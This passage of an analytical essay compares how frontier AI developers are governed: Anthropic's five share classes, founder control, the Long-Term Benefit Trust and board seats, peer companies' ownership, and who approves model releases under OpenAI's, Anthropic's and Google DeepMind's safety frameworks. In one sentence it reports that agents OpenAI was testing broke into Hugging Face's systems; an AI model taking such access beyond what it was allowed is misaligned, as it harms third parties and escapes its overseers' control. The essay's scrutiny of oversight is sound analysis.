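The charter did contain an override, according to *Source Check* (2026) from Longterm Wiki, an online reference that uses a language model to check its entries against documents. Starting a year after the Trust's powers had fully phased in, stockholders could change the Trust with 85% of the voting power. They could also change it with 75% of the founders' voting common stock, though this route may have carried a further condition. Longterm Wiki gives a lower general threshold of 75% for the earlier period, which fits the lawyers' statement that the requirement would rise.

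If these figures are right, Stein-Perlman was right that stockholders could override the trustees, but Amazon and Google may not have been the stockholders to worry about. Outside investors would have needed almost every large holder to join them, whereas the founders might have had their own way to do so.

### The five share classes

Anthropic rebuilt its share structure for its stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and that they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which NDTV Profit and thezvi describe similarly.

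| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders personally and other shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and a charitable fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board, with a restriction on one seat | None |
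| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain special matters | None |

General matters are those put to all shareholders, including shareholder proposals and elections for board seats other than the Trust's. Anthropic told investors that the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report. The company also warned that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult.

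Amazon and Google now hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote, so much of the danger Stein-Perlman saw in them is gone. However, a Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to the charitable fund, which will hold Class N shares and so won't become a large voting bloc.

According to thezvi, employees receive votes in Class E, one of the five classes, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given away shares has less to gain personally from a higher share price, so the rule gives the most votes to the staff with the weakest financial motive, at least for those shares.

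### If every public shareholder opposed the founders

Suppose that every public shareholder votes for a proposal and the founders oppose it. The founders win, by 50.1% to at most 49.9%.

Issuing more stock would reduce the fraction of Anthropic that the founders own but not their control over general votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that, for each of these votes, the charter sets the weight of the single Class F share at 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 12.05 billion.

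The founders also own Class A shares personally, so the public's share of the vote is below 49.9%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some stock options. At the offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion.

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to cast the whole Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members therefore control it. The other three could vote their own Class A shares with the public and still lose. Even with his sister's vote, Dario Amodei would need two more founders to direct the share. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in the Class F vote.

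Fewer founders may be needed for a majority later, because only those still at the company have a vote. Three would be enough if five remained, and two if three remained. If those two were the Amodei siblings, they could outvote every other shareholder on general matters. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, which would make this harder.

Public shareholders can still decide a vote if the founders are split. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. Without a majority among the founders, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion, as long as there is a quorum. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the proposal, so will 60% of the Class F votes, and it passes. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders would have "zero voice" in how the company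 is run. That is slightly too strong, although seven people who have worked together for years may rarely be so evenly divided.

### Who fills the seven board seats

The founders' 50.1% does not give them a majority of the board. The Associated Press report on the company's filing divides the seven seats as follows:

- The Trust elects three directors by itself.
- Shareholders elect another three, so the founders can choose them.
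- The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

The Trust therefore elects a majority of the board, because the seventh seat gives it four. However, it can fill only three seats without anyone else's agreement. The Associated Press expected the founders to control the nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it.

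Anthropic can put an executive on that committee only because the Trust's formal majority makes Anthropic a controlled company. A founder can therefore sit on the committee, which can prevent the Trust from using that majority.

#### If the committee refuses consent

The Associated Press did not say what happens after a refusal. Under Delaware's default rules, a director normally stays in office until a successor takes over, unless the director resigns or is removed. If the Trust wanted to replace a sitting seventh director, a refusal would probably leave that person on the board. If the seat were already empty, a refusal would leave six directors, three from each side, and a tied vote would defeat a motion.

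Suppose the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei and persuaded their three directors to vote to dismiss him, while the three shareholder-elected directors backed him. A seventh director would have the deciding vote. If that seat were empty, the motion would fail by three votes to three and he would remain chief executive. A tie favours whoever already runs the company, so it would hurt the founders only when they needed the board to approve something new, such as a large contract or a share issue, which the Trust's three directors could block.

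Directors might not vote as blocs, because the Trust can choose directors but cannot instruct them, and each director owes duties to the company as a whole. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. If a dangerous model were due for release in a few days, the trustees might not have time to remove directors.

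The seventh director could also affect who sits on the nominating committee. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so four directors who agreed with the Trust might be able to replace the committee's members, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws prevent it. The seventh director may therefore matter more than any other, and a founder-controlled committee would have a say in choosing that director from the beginning.

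Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official in the Trump administration, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Neither is a founder of Anthropic. The report does not mention the committee having the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

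### Who can now change or end the Trust?

The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to thezvi, who does not say how many votes this requires. Employees presumably take part through their Class E votes, since those exist only for special matters. Libnanews reports that the Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment but does not state them, so it is unclear whether the old stockholder supermajority still applies alongside the new arrangement.

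Even if the supermajority power to remove the Trust survives, outside investors could no longer use it alone. They have less than half of the votes on a general vote, so they would need the founders' support. If the old 85% threshold still applied and Anthropic counted the Class F votes towards it, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders could seek those votes from employees instead of outside investors.

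The power to override the Trust has therefore shifted from investors towards people inside the company. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in November 2023 and influenced the outcome by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees now have a formal role in a similar dispute.

This has some merit, because trustees can be wrong and employees understand the technology better than most investors do. Those with the most Class E votes have also given up a good deal of money. But employees would be choosing between the trustees and the founders, who run the company and whom many of them joined to work for. The Trust is most useful if the founders make a serious mistake that employees have not recognised, and in that case employees would probably side with the founders. I expect this risk to outweigh the benefit of their expertise.

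The founders and employees may face a procedural obstacle to weakening the Trust, because the board must first propose any charter amendment. The Trust's three directors and the seventh director could block such a proposal if they voted together, but if the seventh director sided with the founders, it would pass the board by four votes to three. As the only holder of Class T stock, the Trust would normally also have a separate vote on any change that harmed its special rights. The founders and employees could overrule the Trust only if the charter already contained a mechanism for doing so.

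Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone not bound by its mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose in that case. This is a weak substitute for the Trust, because directors of a public benefit corporation have so much freedom in how they balance its interests.

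### When the founders leave

Founder control ends after most of the founders have gone. Libnanews, describing the final prospectus, reports that once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. That is about 18 months in total. The Los Angeles Times, writing about the preliminary prospectus in October, put the delay at about three years. Anthropic may have changed the terms, or one of the accounts may be mistaken. The Libnanews account is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and describes the later document. Founder control can also end in other ways, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC.

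The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time. The Trust then keeps its right to appoint its directors, and Class A shareholders elect the rest and decide general matters. The Trust should be much stronger at that point, because the founders' block of votes and the employees' special votes would no longer exist to override it.

That may come too late for the decisions the Trust was designed for. thezvi expects founder control to last beyond the point when Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If Anthropic is right about the timing, the founders will still have their 50.1% when the company makes its most dangerous choices.

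When Class F ends, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so that only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies once widely used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. As long as the Trust can elect a majority, a hostile buyer could not take over the board by buying Class A shares, even without staggered terms, so those terms would matter more if the Class T stock ended too.

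### What outsiders learned from the prospectus

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, professional analysts did not know who would control the company. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* treated founder control and the future of the Trust as open questions. By September, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that the founders would receive extra votes, but the terms were not final.

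The prospectus revealed the exact size of the founders' vote, the members of Founder LLC and the rule for when they disagree. It also revealed the consent requirement for the seventh director, which matters most for judging the Trust's power. Someone who knew only what Anthropic had said since 2023, that the Trust would elect a majority of the board, would have overestimated that power.

The missing amendment thresholds may not be secret. Companies must attach their charter and bylaws to a registration statement, which is a better place than press coverage to look for how many votes it takes to change the Class T stock. Stein-Perlman's request for publication of the Trust Agreement still matters because the agreement is a separate contract, and the charter alone may not show when the company can withhold information from trustees or what trustees must discuss with the company before acting.

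Little is public about how the trustees use their powers. Anthropic announces new trustees and directors, but outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have ever been refused information or have rejected a candidate the founders wanted. A record of either would be better evidence of the Trust's independence than further descriptions of its share class.

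## How are the other frontier developers governed?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company's chief executive, and no other frontier developer has announced a safety body with that power. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind) and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Microsoft answers to ordinary shareholders, and Mistral is private. The Chinese developers are privately controlled, but the state and the Communist Party have formal powers over them. At each company, it matters who elects the board, who can dismiss the head of AI, and whether anyone responsible for safety has a power that the chief executive cannot override.

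### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Google, which Alphabet owns. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Pichai can dismiss Hassabis, Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and shareholders elect the whole board every year.

Two of those shareholders, Google's co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have more than half of the votes. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none, and Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they had 52.7% of the votes but owned about 11% of the voting shares. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed.

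When Larry Page and Sergey Brin agree, Alphabet's other shareholders cannot outvote them. All ten shareholder proposals failed at the annual meeting in June 2026, including one to give every share an equal vote, which received about 31% of the votes. If Page and Brin both voted against it, as the board had recommended, then nearly three quarters of the other votes cast were in favour.

Another failed proposal concerned the board's oversight of AI. Alphabet replied that the full board was already responsible for AI risks and had enough technical expertise not to need a prescribed structure. In October 2025 the board had created a Risk and Compliance Committee of independent directors to help it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee can hire outside advisers at Alphabet's expense without asking management. The full board could order Pichai to hold back a model,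 but its directors depend on Page and Brin for re-election.

#### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never publicly named the board's members.

For several years the founders also tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that Google had called off the talks and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

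DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because they were asking Google to give up control it had already bought. Google owned DeepMind outright, covered its losses, and in 2019 waived about £1.1 billion of its debt. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit existed before OpenAI had investors, and Anthropic created its trust while it was raising money from investors.

Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils, which it described in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two DeepMind executives, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, works on the risks of much more capable systems. The insiders who run these councils should know more about the models than a part-time director would. But they work for DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, who works for Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, and Google has not said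 that either council can hold back a model that the two CEOs want to release.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls the election of its directors. Meta has two share classes with different voting rights. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the responsible-investment network PRI, reproduces an investor resolution that puts his share of the votes at more than 61%. The investors behind it want to abolish the two-class structure, but they had little reason to misstate a figure that Meta has to disclose every year.

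Meta's board is independent by the usual measures, but its independence from management means less because Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also has the votes to decide whether directors keep their seats. Of the twelve directors nominated in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), all except Zuckerberg count as independent. Only independent directors sit on the committee that handles nominations and pay, although Meta, as a controlled company, could claim the same exemption as Anthropic. The board could formally vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors who had voted against him, at the latest at the next annual meeting.

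In 2026, investors asked Meta to move towards one vote per share, and separately to publish voting results for each share class, which would show how shareholders other than Zuckerberg had voted. The board opposed both requests and called the extra disclosure unnecessary. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that shareholders rejected the outside proposals. Holders of just over 92% of the votes took part, so Zuckerberg alone would have cast about two thirds of those cast.

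Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer in 2025, and can dismiss whoever holds that job. The same year, Meta's board created a risk and strategy committee to oversee "core strategic business risks and opportunities", a phrase that covers falling behind competitors as well as causing harm. The board's audit and privacy committee oversees how Meta uses data for AI. Meta has not said that either committee can stop a release.

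Since 2020, an outside Oversight Board has reviewed Meta's disputed decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has promised to follow its rulings on those posts. Zuckerberg could presumably create a similar board for AI models. It would have to rule before a model's release, though, because withdrawing a model is much harder than restoring a post, especially if Meta has let people download the model.

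### xAI and SpaceX

xAI makes the Grok models. Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company and converted it the next month into a benefit corporation, roughly Nevada's equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. The stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to a governance summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. In May 2024 xAI ended that status without announcing it.

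Six months later, xAI told a court in its lawsuit against OpenAI that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. It repeated the claim as late as May 2025, a year after it had given up that status. This may have been a lawyer's oversight, but Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission when his own company had already dropped its legal commitment to one.

The change became public only in August 2025. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index still listed xAI as a benefit corporation. That spring, Fan and Nguyen had grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a company with a novel governance structure. Nevada's public company records showed the change, but hardly anyone seems to have checked them.

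The public may have lost a real check on xAI when the company stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation. The July index claims that the state's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but it cites news articles and a state press release rather than the statute. It was also wrong about xAI's status, so the claim needs verifying. Nevada benefit corporations must also report annually on their public benefit. xAI's other duties were probably as loose as Delaware's, and I doubt they would have changed many decisions at a company Musk controlled.

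xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026. xAI's old goal of understanding the universe survives in SpaceX's mission statement, but SpaceX is a Texas corporation and a mission statement creates no legal duty to the public.

#### Musk's votes after the listing

Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX's IPO. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share afterwards at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their full option to buy more. He owns about 46% of the shares, but his share of the votes is larger because Class B shares carry ten votes each.

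Class B shareholders alone also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. Musk owns more than 90% of that class, so he could sell most of his ordinary Class A shares and still choose a majority of the board.

Musk's position at SpaceX is even safer than Zuckerberg's at Meta. Only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so in practice only he can dismiss himself. Zuckerberg could defeat a hostile board by replacing its members, but SpaceX's directors have no formal power to dismiss Musk.

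Shareholders other than Musk have few ways to object. To sue directors on the company's behalf, they need 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. To put most proposals to a vote, they must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Together they hold less than 18% of the voting power, so nobody can meet the 67% requirement without soliciting Musk.

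SpaceX also told investors that it would use the exemptions for controlled companies, and that it did not expect its pay and nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors. Its charter allows Musk to run competing businesses and direct business opportunities to them instead of to SpaceX. There is no public sign that xAI or SpaceX has a safety body whose decisions would bind him.

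xAI's other founders also provide little counterweight to Musk. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing did not mention the exodus of xAI co-founders after the merger. Musk needs no one else's support, whereas Dario Amodei needs three other Anthropic founders to direct their shared block of votes.

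Musk also controls SpaceX, which sells computing power to a competitor, Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios. Anthropic's charter gives Musk no say in how the company is run, but a supplier on that scale could have considerable practical power over it.

### Microsoft and Mistral

Microsoft depended largely on OpenAI's models until it began building its own on a larger scale. In March 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, in charge of a new unit, Microsoft AI. In October 2025 a revised agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence independently.

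Microsoft has the most conventional structure of the large American developers. It has one class of common stock with one vote per share, and no founder or investor controls it. Shareholders elect the directors every year. The directors can dismiss the CEO, Satya Nadella, and he can dismiss the head of Microsoft AI. One board committee reviews the company's policies on responsible AI, but Microsoft has not announced a committee that can stop a model against Nadella's wishes.

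A chief executive at Microsoft is therefore easier to replace than one at Meta or SpaceX. Whether this makes the company safer depends on what its shareholders want, because they could remove a chief executive for being reckless or for cautious delays that cost them money.

Mistral, the leading French developer, is privately held. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in 2023, and Mensch is chief executive. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion for about an 11% stake and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, an advisory body.

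Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company form that lets founders and investors decide in the articles of association how to appoint and dismiss the company's president. Companies must file those articles in a public register, but shareholder agreements, which often determine who has final control, can stay private. Mistral has not announced a safety body with power over its management.

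### The Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's index accurately lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai as for-profit companies, but that label doesn't show the large differences in who controls them.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. Company records that journalists examined in early 2025 showed that Liang owned more than 80% of DeepSeek. He also runs the company, and his majority stake meant that nobody else could dismiss him at that time. DeepSeek publishes very little about how it makes decisions, although it publishes a good deal about how its models work.

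Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong and discloses far more. Unusually, the Alibaba Partnership, a group drawn mainly from the company's senior managers, has the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this right takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. Like Anthropic's trust, the Partnership can shape a majority of the board without owning a majority of the shares. Unlike the trust, which was meant to put some distance between the board and people with money at stake, it keeps the board close to management.

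Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its early investors included funds linked to several Chinese city governments. Shareholders elect its directors, and as a listed company it must disclose its major shareholders and publish annual accounts. None of the three developers has announced an internal safety body that could overrule its chief executive.

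#### What the state and the Party can do

China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and the Party's constitution requires a branch wherever at least three members work. In a private company, the branch's formal job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, but it does not appoint the directors.

The state can obtain that power by buying a "special management share", often called a golden share. This is usually a stake of about 1% with a board seat or a veto. A state-backed investor holds one in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and can appoint one of its three directors. In 2023 the press reported that a fund linked to China's internet regulator had bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary that dealt with media rather than AI models. Legally, a golden share resembles the special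 shares held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, because it gives its holder far more control than its price would normally buy.

The regulator has more direct power over releases. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and a chief executive cannot override a refusal. The rules cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but their first requirement is that content uphold "core socialist values", so a model could comply and still help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt systems not offered to the public in China, so they do not cover training or internal use.

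The state's practical power goes well beyond these rules. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Chinese developers are therefore less free than American ones to defy their government, but outsiders cannot reliably tell how often officials intervene in decisions about AI models, or whether they do so for safety reasons.

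### The companies compared

"None announced" in the last column means that the company has not publicly described such a power. A private arrangement could still exist.

| Developer | Who elects the board? | Who can dismiss the head of AI? | Safety body the chief executive cannot override |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board | Yes: the Safety and Security Committee can halt releases |
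| Anthropic | The Trust elects three of seven directors alone and a fourth with a committee's consent; shareholders, led by the founders, elect three | The board | None announced; the Trust's power is over directors, not releases |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders; Page and Brin have 52.7% of votes | Alphabet's chief executive | None announced; two internal councils |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has over 61% of votes | Zuckerberg | None announced |
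| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk has about 82% of votes | Musk, whom only Class B holders can remove | None announced |
| Microsoft AI | Shareholders, one vote per share | Microsoft's chief executive | None announced |
| Mistral | Depends on its articles and shareholder agreements | Depends on the same documents | None announced |
| DeepSeek | Liang, by his majority stake in early 2025 | Liang | None announced; the state can block public services |
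| Alibaba | Shareholders, with a majority nominated by the Alibaba Partnership | Alibaba's management | None announced; the state can block public services |
| Z.ai | Shareholders | The board | None announced; the state can block public services |

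## Who decides whether a model is trained, released or held back?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one senior member of staff decide together, and at Google DeepMind an internal forum approves releases. Boards, committees and trustees mostly become involved later, when they can object to a decision or learn of it. Each company describes its procedure in a safety framework that it wrote and can change.

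### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, meaning the model would significantly increase an existing danger. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, meaning it could create a new kind of danger, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

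Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The SAG can ask for more evidence first, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also considers a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. It can then recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards, or it can request more testing of the safeguards.

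The SAG only advises, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". He or his delegate also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Under the framework, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can decide without it.

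This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible and prevents disagreement within an advisory group from delaying an urgent repair. But a member of the group who thinks a release is dangerous cannot stop it with a vote, and needs the chief executive's approval to be reappointed.

The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision. These provisions date from April 2025, six months before the agreements that confirmed the SSC's power to halt a release, so they understate what the committee can do. OpenAI (2025) had already told governments before the framework that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee also approves the general criteria for launching models.

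However, no step in the framework requires the SSC to approve a particular release. Unless the unpublished contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the company adds such a step, a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. Part-time directors therefore have to notice a problem in time to act.

The framework covers training in less detail and doesn't require anyone to approve the start of a training run. It does cover powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be adequate. Since OpenAI sets that standard, it also decides when the halt can end.

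Changes to the framework are decided in the same way as releases. The SAG reviews a proposal and recommends a decision, leadership decides, and the board can step in. The chief executive can therefore change the rules that guide his own decisions, subject to the SSC's separate powers.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

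#### Safety staff under the head of research

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety department under its research leadership. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had held senior safety roles at OpenAI, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily. The department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would let safety engineers influence model development, product design and launch decisions much earlier. OpenAI kept its separate post of head of preparedness, whose holder works to anticipate and reduce severe risks.

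Chen's reason is a good one, because a safety team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except object, and by then acting on an objection is expensive. Researchers also need safety advice during development, as OpenAI learned that same month when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The new reporting line is a concern because the people who might warn that a model is not ready work for someone who is also responsible for research. A manager in that position has reasons to want the model finished, and she influences her staff's pay, promotion and workload. Even if she would not suppress a warning, staff may soften it before it reaches her. This could also affect the advice Altman receives, because the SAG oversees the framework in partnership with the head of the safety organisation. The reporting line would matter much less if that person could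 take a disagreement directly to the SSC.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is built around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, as well as any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than earlier reports described. The report must set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

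Anthropic's own experts write the report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. Once they have approved the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decisions and the internal feedback, so the directors and trustees normally find out after the decision has been made.

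The responsible scaling officer approves relevant training and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, proposes changes to it, and settles questions about what it means. Staff who think the officer has broken the policy can complain to a member of the board.

#### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic might argue that releasing a dangerous model would add little to the total risk because competitors already offer models that are just as dangerous. If an argument based on what competitors are doing plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the procedure changes, and both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

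This gives the trustees something close to a veto over a release, whereas their powers under the charter concern who sits on the board. Anthropic has also put the veto in a sensible place, because almost any company in a race can say that someone else would have done the same thing, and the people competing are badly placed to judge when that is true.

The requirement has two weaknesses. First, the policy leaves questions of interpretation, such as whether the comparison with rivals played a major role, to the responsible scaling officer, who helped make the decision. The trustees receive the report, though, so they could challenge an obvious misclassification. Second, the veto exists only in the policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust.

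OpenAI has a similar provision. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are substantively stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's framework does not require the board or any outside body to agree that the company has met them.

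#### Releases between reports

Anthropic may release several models between two Risk Reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis when it releases the model. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The policy details who approves and receives a full Risk Report, but it does not clearly apply those steps to the shorter analyses.

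Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust's members regularly, and they can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees who doubt the company's account of a model can therefore get a second opinion without first replacing a director. However, the review might arrive after the model's release, because the policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment and generally does not require the company to wait for them.

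### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model might cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its risk assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable.

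According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while separate reviews cover the products that use those models. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members complements these reviews. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council, discussed in the previous section, as "advising and partnering with" the company's research and product teams.

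The Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council could help, because they could take a concern to the board that oversees Sundar Pichai. But a company forum authorised to approve releases is only as independent as its members. If they all report to Demis Hassabis, their approval adds expertise to his judgement but doesn't limit it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the April changes but called the new governance section thin, and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

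| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and, usually, outside experts | The Responsibility and Safety Council, among others |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or his delegate | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The Launch Review forum |
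| Who else can stop a release? | The SSC and the board | The board; also the Trust, if the case relies heavily on rivals' conduct | Presumably executives at Google DeepMind and Google, and Alphabet's board |
| Who changes the framework? | The chief executive or his delegate; the board can reverse | The board, after consulting the Trust | Not clear |

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

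Anthropic's policy once contained a much stronger promise. In its summary of the 2024 version, Anthropic affirmed "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic could not make it safe enough, Anthropic was supposed to stop, whatever its competitors did.

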